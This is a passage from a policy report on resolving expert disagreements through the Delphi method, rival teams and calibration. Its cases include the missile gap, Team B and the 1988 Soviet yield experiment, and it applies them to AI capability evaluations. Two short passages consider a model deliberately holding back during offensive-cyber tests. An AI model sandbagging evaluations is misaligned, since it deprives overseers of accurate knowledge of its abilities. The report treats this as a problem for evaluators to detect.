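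The Delphi method keeps much of the benefit of discussion while reducing the pressure to conform. Participants first give independent estimates and reasons. A moderator circulates them anonymously, everyone revises their estimate, and the process repeats. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which this usually worked better than ordinary group discussion or independent estimates alone. Anonymity may be impossible when only two institutes take part, but they can still submit sealed estimates before talking. They should publish the estimates from both rounds so that a decision maker can see how much of the agreement came after the discussion.

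### Assigned critics and the analysis of competing hypotheses

A commissioner who distrusts a consensus can appoint someone to argue against it, which is cheaper than running another test. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with devil's advocates, whom the researchers assigned to argue one. Sincere dissenters prompted the other members to produce more and better ideas than devil's advocates did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate held the assigned view. In some cases, devil's advocates led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

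A commissioner should therefore look for people who actually doubt the official estimate before assigning anyone to play the critic. However, the experiments measured the ideas people produced in short laboratory discussions, not the accuracy of their forecasts. They also do not show that an assigned critic is worse than none, and a 1990 meta-analysis by the management scholar Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice alone.

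Intelligence agencies have also tried to improve judgment by giving analysts a procedure. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the plausible explanations, makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks in each cell whether the evidence fits the explanation. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, because evidence that fits every explanation does not help to choose between them.

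Suppose a model fails to break into a test network. It may lack the skill, the harness may be poor, or the model may be holding back. The failure fits all three explanations equally well. If the model succeeds after the testers fix its memory, that is strong evidence against a lack of skill. Checking the evidence against each explanation can therefore direct the testers to a useful experiment. It can also mislead them if they count weak and strong evidence equally, or count one fact several times because it appears in several reports.

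The psychologists David Mandel and Mandeep Dhami and their colleagues tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts and published their findings in 2018 and 2019. They trained some of the analysts to use it and let the others work as they liked. Both groups worked on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent than those of the untrained group. The evidence on whether it reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief was mixed.

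One small study with an artificial problem cannot settle the technique's value, and the trained analysts skipped some of the steps. But a procedure that newly trained professionals don't follow is unlikely to help much in a hurried assessment. Simple arithmetic worked much better. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. A commissioner with several analysts may get more from collecting their estimates separately than from training them to fill in the same table.

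Averaging and rival teams can both fail when everyone uses the same evidence and that evidence is wrong. Much of the reporting on Iraq's weapons in 2002 was wrong, for example, and a second team reading the same files might have repeated the mistake. The commissioner should therefore let a rival team request new tests or raw records, and should not appoint one as a substitute for independent data.

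### Matching the form to the dispute

The parties can usually combine these forms by working separately first, exchanging results and reasons, and then running a shared test on whatever they still disagree about. This order matters because they can no longer make independent estimates once they have seen each other's numbers. If they can afford only one exercise, it is best to choose the form based on which part of the assessment they dispute.

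The table below marks a match as resting on evidence only if experiments have tested something close to the recommended arrangement. None of those experiments directly compared the three forms on AI evaluations, so even the better-supported matches require some extrapolation.

| Part of the dispute | Form most likely to help | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Parallel tests with separately written tasks, then a joint review of surprising results | Different task writers are less likely to make the same mistake | Judgment, supported by the error formula |
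| Elicitation and harness, to find a model's best performance | Parallel attempts, taking the best result that did not involve cheating | One success can reveal an ability that other teams missed | Judgment, supported by the probability calculation |
| Elicitation and harness, to compare models | A shared test with the same settings | Some of the shared error cancels out | Judgment, supported by the error formula |
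| Scoring | Separate scoring of the same saved runs, then discussion of the differences | Hidden choices become visible, although the scores may stay apart | Evidence from the many-analysts studies |
| From test to real effect, when data are scarce | Independent estimates, an exchange of reasons, then revised estimates | Individuals can learn from each other while the first estimates remain on record | Evidence from estimation experiments and the Delphi method |
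| From test to real effect, when both sides accept the data but read them differently | A rival team of sincere sceptics, or an adversarial collaboration if a new study could decide the matter | Real doubts are more likely to prompt new ideas than assigned ones | Mostly judgment; the experiments on dissent did not measure accuracy |
| Burden of proof | None of the three; the responsible officials set a decision rule | More accurate estimates cannot settle how much risk to accept | Judgment |

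## Setting up a rival team: members, question and judge

A commissioner who appoints a rival team must decide who sits on it, what to ask, what evidence to share, who will judge the result and what to publish. Three American disputes about long-range missiles show what can go wrong with these choices. The earliest had no separate team. The armed services and the CIA set out their disagreement in a single official document, and the services' written dissents served as a rival estimate.

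| Choice | Missile gap, 1957–61 | Team B, 1976 | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Intelligence agencies with different interests | Three panels of outside experts | Nine outsiders picked by leaders of both parties in Congress |
| Question | How many missiles will the Soviet Union deploy? | Do the data support a more threatening view of Soviet forces? | What missile threats could emerge, and with how much warning? |
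| Evidence | Shared intelligence with large gaps | The official analysts' data | Classified intelligence and outside briefings |
| Judge | None, until satellites provided photographs | None | None |
| Publication | Secret text with dissents in footnotes | Secret reports that partly leaked | A public summary |

### The missile gap, 1957–61

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. US intelligence agencies then had to forecast the size of the Soviet ICBM force in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a coordinated written judgment in which any agency can record a dissent. The NIE of December 1957 allowed for up to 500 missiles by mid-1961. The Soviet Union had four in 1961, according to the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

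By 1960 the agencies disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their forecasts for mid-1961, and the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the text of the August 1960 NIE, gives those for mid-1963. The agencies revised both sets in September 1961.

| Agency | 1961 launchers, as forecast in 1960 | 1961 launchers, as revised in September 1961 | Mid-1963 launchers, as forecast in 1960 | Mid-1963 launchers, as revised in September 1961 |
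|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | About 50 | 700 | About 250 |
| CIA | 150 | 10 to 25 | 400 | 75 to 125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10 to 25 | 200 | 75 to 125 |

In August 1960 the agencies had little direct evidence. They had identified no missile troop training and no launch site apart from the known test range, so they tried to work out what the Soviet Union would want. They calculated how many missiles it would need to disable American bomber bases, but the answer depended too heavily on their assumptions to be reliable. The Air Force argued from Soviet doctrine and history that Moscow would seek military superiority. The Army replied that the lack of visible deployment was important evidence, and that the other agencies were overestimating because they dismissed it.

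The agencies also drew opposite conclusions from a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force took the pause to mean that the missile worked and was already going into service. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the Soviet engineers had run into problems, but could not prove it. In April 1960 a technical group with members from all of these agencies reported that the test range was the only operational ICBM site. Four months later, the forecasts for mid-1963 still ranged from 200 to 700.

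Satellite photographs ended most of the argument. The CORONA spy satellite's first successful mission, in August 1960, began to reduce the uncertainty, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the revised NIE of September 1961, claims good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts for mid-1963 shrank from 500 launchers to about 150, using the midpoint of the official range. Every agency's forecast also moved closer to the true number of operational launchers, which the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* put at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

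The Air Force could still dissent in September 1961 because the areas without good coverage might have contained more bases. According to Day, a satellite mission late that year definitively proved that they did not.

The photographs could settle the matter partly because the agencies were arguing about something that could be counted in them. CIA (1975) notes that in 1959 the estimates began to emphasize the number of launchers over the total number of missiles. A missile could be stored in a warehouse, but a launch site took up a lot of ground and looked like the installations at the test range.

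While the agencies argued about ICBMs, most of them made the opposite mistake about shorter-range missiles and predicted too few launchers. The August 1960 NIE expected launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles to level off at 250. The Soviet total, including launchers for a longer-range type, reached 709 in 1964. The Air Force had recorded its belief that every missile would have its own launcher, which implied about 750. That figure was close, but the reasoning behind it may have been wrong, since later intelligence suggested that several missiles shared each launcher. Even so, a team with a poor record on one question may be worth hearing on another.

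The Army and Navy expected half as many Soviet ICBMs as the CIA did, but this disagreement was recorded in secret footnotes that officials could read and the public could not. The supposed missile gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the estimates contributed to the alarm, but attributes it mainly to the surge in Soviet missile and space activity.

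### Team B, 1976

After 1961 the estimates were too low rather than too high. The 1964 NIE forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. Even the Air Force's dissenting forecast of 600 to 900 was too low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges a general tendency to underestimate Soviet forces in the 1960s.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed in August 1975 that a second group assess the same data. CIA director William Colby resisted. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976, when President Ford faced a challenge from hardliners in his own party, according to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*.

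"Team B" consisted of three panels. The historian Anne Cahn, quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, writes that one studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, one the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and one Soviet policy and objectives. The objectives panel received most of the attention. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Several members were well-known critics of the arms talks and of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. The advisory board that had asked for the review also helped choose the members.

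The wording of the question favoured one answer. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the task as finding out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the NIEs stated. Nobody asked the panel to look for a good case that Soviet aims were less threatening.

The panels had access to the official analysts' data. The two sides worked separately, with only occasional contact, until the panels finished their first drafts, then met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes a useful exchange on the technical questions but little exchange on Soviet objectives. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents. The objectives panel also spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the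 board and the CIA director had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the new estimate.

Someone leaked details to the press, and an article in December 1976 claimed that Team B had turned NIE 11-3/8-76 around "180 degrees". The committee found this claim wrong. Garthoff thinks the panel made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged the military agencies, but had little direct effect on the estimate.

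The final text said that the Soviet Union was striving for the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war, without saying whether this was realistic. The military agencies dissented because they thought Soviet leaders considered it attainable. The State Department dissented because it doubted that those leaders saw it as a practical aim. The exercise did not reconcile these positions, but the dissents showed where the agencies differed. The Air Force had been recording a similar view of Soviet aims since 1960, so the objectives panel largely repeated an opinion already in the official process. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, replied that for years such dissents had appeared only in small footnotes.

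### What the Senate committee found, and who was right

The committee concluded that outside review was legitimate and that the panels had made valid criticisms, especially on technical matters. It mainly objected that the objectives panel represented only "one segment of the spectrum of opinion", which made the outcome predictable. It wanted outside reviews to continue, but with broader panels and closer supervision.

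A panel's verdict is less informative when it is predictable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the official estimate is too low. A panel of hawks would call it too low 95% of the time if that were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so that verdict would raise the probability only to 54%. A balanced panel that would say the same 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false would raise the probability to 73%. The hawks' verdict would be most informative if they went against their inclinations and said the estimate was not too low, which would reduce the probability to 20%.

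Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the committee's objection missed the purpose of the exercise. He argued that appointing people who disagreed with the estimators was a reasonable way to find out why past estimates had been misleading, just as a review in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. His argument is a good reason to read such a panel's evidence carefully, but not to give its verdict much weight. Senator Gary Hart saw the exercise as cover for political pressure on the NIE and thought it had discouraged more balanced views.

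Wallop's best objection was to the committee's decision not to judge which side was right. He argued that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. In 1978 it was too early to check many of Team B's forecasts, but Garthoff later compared them with what happened.

| Subject | Team B's position in 1976 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
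| SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | Accurate enough to raise fears for American missile silos | Less accurate than Team B thought |
| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | The Soviet Union might convert them to ICBMs | It converted none |
| Military spending | Economic pressures were unlikely to limit the build-up | Moscow had just slowed its spending and did not speed it up for nine years |

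The panel's central charge against the NIEs was "mirror-imaging", meaning that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. Pipes went on defending the panel, including in the magazine *Commentary* in 1986. Cahn's book on the episode, subtitled *The Right Attacks the CIA*, is much more hostile. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved wrong.

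Garthoff was not a neutral judge, since he had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and later on the arms talks. But his case rests on specific forecasts that anyone can check, and the errors in the table all exaggerate the threat. His history partly supports Pipes on mirror-imaging. He blames it for the failure to expect so many medium-range missiles, and finds it hard to understand why the estimators of the 1960s doubted that Moscow would want to match American forces. Pipes's panel had a reasonable explanation for past errors, but it did not produce better forecasts. It may even have made the same mistake about the Backfire, a medium-range bomber. Americans who feared it would be used to attack the United States were thinking of their own main concern, while the Soviet Union deployed it for use closer to home.

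*Team B*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, examines whether the outside experts contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. Their influence is hard to isolate because some of the people behind the exercise were also campaigning publicly against détente.

### The Rumsfeld Commission, 1998

A 1995 US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) concluded that in the next 15 years no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Many Republicans in Congress, who wanted a national missile defence, thought this complacent. A review panel led by the former CIA director Robert Gates found no political bias in the estimate but did find weaknesses in its analysis.

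Congress then created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Ford's defence secretary. Republican leaders chose six of its nine members and Democratic leaders chose three. The members included Paul Wolfowitz, who had served on Team B's objectives panel, and Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence. In July 1998 all nine agreed that North Korea and Iran could each threaten the United States with a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, and that Iraq would need about ten. They warned that the US government might not know about such a decision for several years.

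Garwin's agreement made the report more persuasive, because he was not looking for reasons to build a missile defence. He also did not think the finding justified the system its supporters wanted. The members could agree about what was technically possible while disagreeing about what the government should do.

On 31 August North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to put a satellite into orbit. American analysts had expected a launch, but not the rocket's third stage. The next NIE, in September 1999, said that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably one from Iran and possibly one from Iraq. This appeared to vindicate the commission, though the agencies had also changed the question they were answering. Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed to three changes.

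| Part of the question | 1995 estimate | 1999 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What countries were likely to do | What they could do, as well as what was likely |
| Event that counts | Deployment of a missile | First successful flight test |
| Area under threat | The 48 contiguous states | Any part of the United States, including Alaska and Hawaii |

Any of these changes could bring the expected date forward without new evidence. Cirincione thought that one of them, counting the first test instead of deployment, brought it forward by about five years. Alaska is also much closer to North Korea than most of the United States is, so a shorter-range missile would count.

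The North Korean launch did provide new evidence. An ICBM needs several stages, and North Korea had now shown it could build a three-stage rocket and get the stages to separate. That justified more concern about North Korea, and perhaps some about countries that might buy its technology. It was much weaker evidence about Iraq. The launch probably explains part of the change for North Korea, and the new standards explain much of the rest. To measure the two effects, the agencies could have answered the 1995 and 1999 questions again, each with the other year's evidence.

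The original forecast held up well. By 2010, when its 15-year period ended, neither North Korea nor Iran had successfully tested an ICBM. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in 2012 and successfully tested ICBMs in 2017, two years after the period covered by the 1999 estimate ended. Iran and Iraq had tested none by 2015.

This does not refute the commission. It said what a country could do within five years of deciding to, and nobody outside those governments knows when, or whether, each one decided. That also makes the commission almost impossible to prove wrong. Its warning was useful for deciding how early to start work on a defence, but an official who read "could within five years" as "probably will by 2003" would have been badly misled.

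### Technical questions and questions of intent

The parties narrowed their differences more on technical questions than on Soviet intentions, though there were important exceptions. The Air Force cut its forecast of Soviet ICBMs by almost two-thirds between August 1960 and September 1961. But it kept its view that Moscow sought decisive superiority, and repeated that view in most NIEs on the subject for the next thirty years.

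The NIEs of the late 1970s show the same contrast. In 1976 the Air Force said that Soviet civil defence had already put the United States at a serious disadvantage. The CIA then estimated that an attack would immediately kill or injure about 120 million Soviet people with little or no preparation, and about 40 million even with full sheltering and evacuation. By the 1980 estimate, nobody dissented on civil defence, although the same document contained a three-way split over Soviet views on winning a nuclear war. But the agencies had also stopped discussing how civil defence might affect Soviet behaviour in a crisis, and dropping that disputed question may explain some of the agreement.

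Other technical disputes lasted for years. The agencies argued about the Backfire bomber's range and role from the mid-1970s into the 1980s, partly because the answer affected arms negotiations. So it matters less whether a question is technical than whether the parties can observe something that would settle it. Satellite photographs made launchers easy to count, but the range of a foreign bomber was harder to establish.

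Two sides can also move closer on a technical question and both be wrong. In 1978 the Senate committee praised the technical panels for exchanging ideas constructively. At about that time, the official estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were rising towards Team B's. Garthoff attributes the rise to Soviet missile tests that went better than expected, not to Team B's arguments. The new estimates were too high, but the agencies did not realise this until 1983. In the meantime they warned that American missile silos would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, a date they later moved to the early 1990s.

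### Composing a rival team on AI capabilities

No government appears to have set up a Team B to challenge an official estimate of AI capabilities. Such a team would have an advantage over the agencies of 1960, because it could often produce the missing evidence by running more tests.

The team should include people who think the official estimate is too low and people who think it is too high. Where possible, they should actually doubt the estimate, not just be assigned to argue against it. Each should write down a probability before seeing the evidence. Neither the model's developer nor those who campaigned for the review should choose the members. If only one side has suitable experts, the commissioner can still appoint them, but should describe the result as the best case for that side. The official analysts should send their senior authors to any debate.

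**Question.** The commissioner should ask for the probability of an event that can be observed by a fixed date. For example, what is the chance that by 1 March a given model will take over an unfamiliar, actively defended test network in at least one of ten attempts, for no more than $10,000 per attempt? The team should separately estimate how likely criminals are to use the model this way within a year of its release. Asking about a single term such as "threat" would mix up what the model could do with what people will do with it. If the commissioner later changes the question, both sides should also answer the old one.

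A review of the official team's past errors can be useful, but it should be a separate task. Otherwise the rival team may spend its time on old mistakes, as Pipes's panel did, and leave the new question unanswered.

The rival team needs the complete records of earlier tests, including failed runs, and the same access to the model as the official evaluators. It also needs money and time to run its own tests. Some questions, such as whether a model is holding back during tests, will remain hard to settle even with these resources. Such disputes are more like the arguments over Soviet intentions, and the commissioner should expect the exercise to narrow them less.

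**Judge.** Before work starts, both sides should accept a judge who had no part in the official estimate. The judge decides which tests are valid and can order a new one when the sides interpret a result differently. After the date in the question passes, the judge compares both sides' forecasts with the outcome. The Senate committee's 1978 review covered only procedure, not accuracy. AI evaluators can often check accuracy much sooner than Cold War analysts could. For example, UK AISI learned within months that its forecast about Zero Energy was wrong.

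The commissioner should promise at the start to publish both sides' probabilities and main reasons on the same day, while withholding details that would help attackers. Team B's conclusions were secret but leaked to the newspapers, so the public first heard them without the official analysts' reply.

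## Calibrating a shared instrument: the dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields

The American agencies argued about Soviet missiles in 1960 because they had little evidence, but the American experts who argued about the size of Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s had good recordings of them. In 1985 seismometers in Norway clearly picked up a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away. The experts disagreed about how to convert the size of a tremor into an explosive yield. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments tested the conversion on explosions that both measured.

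The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual "peaceful" explosions, such as those used in construction. Both governments said they would observe the limits, but by 1988 the US Senate had not consented to either treaty, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet tests. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

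### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends compression waves, known as P waves, deep through the Earth. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by an agency that advised Congress, explains how seismologists turn a recording into a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + B

Here *A* is the size of the ground motion in nanometres, *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *B* corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as large adds one unit of magnitude. Seismologists then average the results from many stations.

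Seismologists convert magnitude to yield with another formula, which they fit to explosions of known yield. American experts knew the yields mainly of their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. But the Nevada site lies above hot, possibly partly molten rock that absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

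Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula for each site. The Nevada formula comes from Murphy (1981) and the Semipalatinsk formula from Ringdal and colleagues (1992), with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. The two formulas give

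Nevada: log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 490 kilotons

Semipalatinsk: log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so Y is about 158 kilotons

The test's estimated yield is more than three times the legal limit under the Nevada formula, but under the Semipalatinsk formula it is so close to the limit that measurement error could explain the excess.

American officials knew about the geology, so they subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula. The experts argued about how large the correction should be. The table shows how much its size affects the estimated yield for a magnitude of 6.1.

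| Correction subtracted before using the Nevada formula | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 490 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 370 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 210 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 158 kilotons |

Each extra 0.1 magnitude units in the correction lowers the yield estimate by about a quarter. Seismologists had no access to the Soviet site, so they estimated the correction by comparing P waves with waves that travel near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For explosions with the same surface-wave magnitude, P waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 units weaker than those from the Soviet site. Measurements of heat flow in the western United States also pointed to unusually hot rock. This evidence was good but mostly indirect. An explosion can also release stress stored in the ground, which distorts the surface waves. Over the previous decade, government panels had repeatedly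 recommended a larger correction, and the government had raised it several times.

### Had the Soviet Union broken the limit?

Those who suspected cheating pointed out that several Soviet tests had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. They also noted that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became larger about two years after the treaty was signed. This meant the Soviets were exceeding the limit only if their earlier tests had already reached it, and nobody knew whether they had. The Soviets may instead have moved their bigger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic site.

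The magnitudes were also weaker evidence than they appeared to be. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Measurement error would produce this result if both countries often tested close to 150 kilotons, since about half of the tests at exactly the limit would appear to exceed it. With a correction of 0.35, P-wave estimates for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153.

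Many experts therefore thought seismologists had answered the question before the two governments ran their experiment. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the whole series of Soviet tests and told the Senate in February 1987 that the pattern was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failing to allow properly for geology had led to overestimates and to false accusations of cheating.

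The Defense Department replied that seismic estimates were too uncertain to rely on. It said they had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. It told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment found this misleading, because a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or below. The chance that three such explosions would all register that low was about 1 in 64,000.

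The second figure holds only if the errors are independent. If the bias correction were too large, it would make every Soviet test look too small, and recording more tests would not reveal the mistake. The office concluded that a country that wanted to cheat could not exploit random error, because it could not predict the direction of the error on a given test, but could exploit a constant underestimate that it knew about.

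Calibration reduces this constant error. Scientists measure the yield of an explosion at the site by an independent method, compare it with the seismic magnitude, and adjust the formula for that site. The adjustment also improves estimates of earlier tests there. The office expected calibration to cut the uncertainty for large explosions from a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 to about 1.3, the best American seismologists could do in Nevada.

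The 1974 treaty already provided for something similar. After ratification, each country would give the other geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, but neither would have a way to check the yields it received. The United States refused to ratify the treaty because it could not measure Soviet tests well enough, and so went without data that might have helped it measure them.

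An episode from 1960 shows why unchecked data might not have helped much. In early test-ban talks, the Soviet delegation said that a 660-ton chemical explosion had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada would. The explosion was a useful reference case, but only the Soviet side had measured it, and the American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept the claim without confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues find the claim understandable now that the difference between the sites is known.

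### Private stations and the Group of Scientific Experts

Private scientists reached the Soviet site before the American government did. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. Soviet authorities approved three stations in May 1986, and the American team left in July to install the first at Karkaralinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986).

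The project also used chemical explosions of known size to study how waves travelled from the area. A seismometer 255 km away clearly recorded one charge of about 10 tons. But a charge of known size can mislead as a reference if it does not pass its energy into the rock in the usual way. In the records that Khalturin and colleagues collected from joint US–Soviet explosions in September 1987, two charges of about 10 tons registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, while a 20-ton charge that blew out of the ground registered only 2.7.

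These charges were about 15,000 times smaller than a 150-kiloton test, so they could not settle the dispute over yields near the limit. But they provided measurements from inside the Soviet Union and showed that Moscow would let American scientists work near the test site.

In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists, to design a different shared instrument, a system for exchanging earthquake and explosion data between countries. Its members agreed on common formats and procedures, then tried them out in large exercises, beginning in 1984. The conference did not ask the group to decide whether such a system would be good enough to verify a test ban, which kept the technical work apart from a political question on which governments disagreed. The group's work later formed the basis of the monitoring network for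 the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but a common data format could not resolve the dispute over which formula to use for estimating yields at Semipalatinsk.

### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

Washington wanted to measure yields with CORRTEX, which uses the shock wave close to the explosion instead of distant tremors. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one holding the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and instruments at the surface track how fast it shortens. Because a larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, scientists can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the surrounding rock. The method is called "hydrodynamic" because rock under such pressure behaves like a fluid. The Reagan administration put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for explosions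 above 50 kilotons.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed on a joint experiment. Each could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. An agreement in May 1988 provided for one explosion in each country.

The United States set off the first explosion, called Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists and their equipment at the site. The test cost $25 million and was held only for this joint experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. American scientists had also brought back rock cores from the Soviet site, which were useful because a hydrodynamic estimate depends on the rock. The cores gave them their first look at Soviet geological data of this kind.

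The Soviet Union set off the second explosion at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with American scientists present. Both countries took hydrodynamic measurements there, and seismologists recorded the tremor from farther away. They could therefore estimate the size of this Soviet explosion in several ways.

*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) applied formulas derived before the experiment to P waves and surface waves. The combined estimate was 113 kilotons, close to the on-site measurements. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated 118 kilotons from Lg waves recorded at four stations within about 750 km. Lg waves travel through the Earth's crust and largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. A Nevada formula for these waves still gave a reasonable estimate for the Soviet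 test, which supports the view that the hot rock caused the bias.

The experiment was a good test of whether a large correction was needed. On the Semipalatinsk formula, a 113-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.0, which the unadjusted Nevada formula would convert to about 360 kilotons. The experiment was a much weaker test of the correction's exact size. The organisers had already agreed that the yield would be between 100 and 150 kilotons, so an estimate in that range was no surprise. Choosing a correction of 0.3 instead of 0.4 changes the estimated yield by about a third, roughly as much as the uncertainty in the measurements.

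In 1989 Soviet scientists provided more reference cases by publishing the yields of some past tests at Semipalatinsk. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* found that adding them to the data hardly changed the formula. The published yields were probably genuine, because they agreed with a relationship that outsiders could derive without them. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) also reports a very good fit to yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

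Calibration still did not make the estimates exact. The formula in *Yields of underground nuclear explosions*, m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y, converts a magnitude of 6.1 to about 112 kilotons, not 158. Different station corrections in its magnitudes may explain part of the gap. But someone judging a single test close to the limit could conclude either that it complied or that it did not, so the whole series of tests is better evidence of compliance than any one of them.

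### What measurement settled and what politics settled

The measurements strongly supported the seismologists who had wanted a large bias correction, which undermined the main technical argument that the Soviet Union had cheated. But they could not settle how much certainty a treaty requires. In 1974 officials had accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two. By the late 1980s the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought the administration had chosen that standard because CORRTEX could meet it.

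The administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every large test. The office suggested using it only to confirm the yields of a few calibration explosions and then relying on seismology, which would be about as accurate by then. Seismometers could also monitor for secret tests elsewhere, which CORRTEX could not do. The administration's position had some merit, since on-site measurement does not depend on a correction for rock deep underground, and a calibration may stop being valid if a country moves its tests to a nearby site with different rock. But the office thought that well-calibrated seismology would leave little room for cheating.

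On the day of the Semipalatinsk explosion, before the methods had been fully compared, the White House declared that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, "our preferred method", was effective. It added that they should allow Moscow to accept the method's routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification protocols that used both approaches. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could make hydrodynamic measurements at the site and record the explosion at designated seismic stations in the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock. The Senate then approved both treaties, which took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the United States never used these rights on a Soviet explosion.

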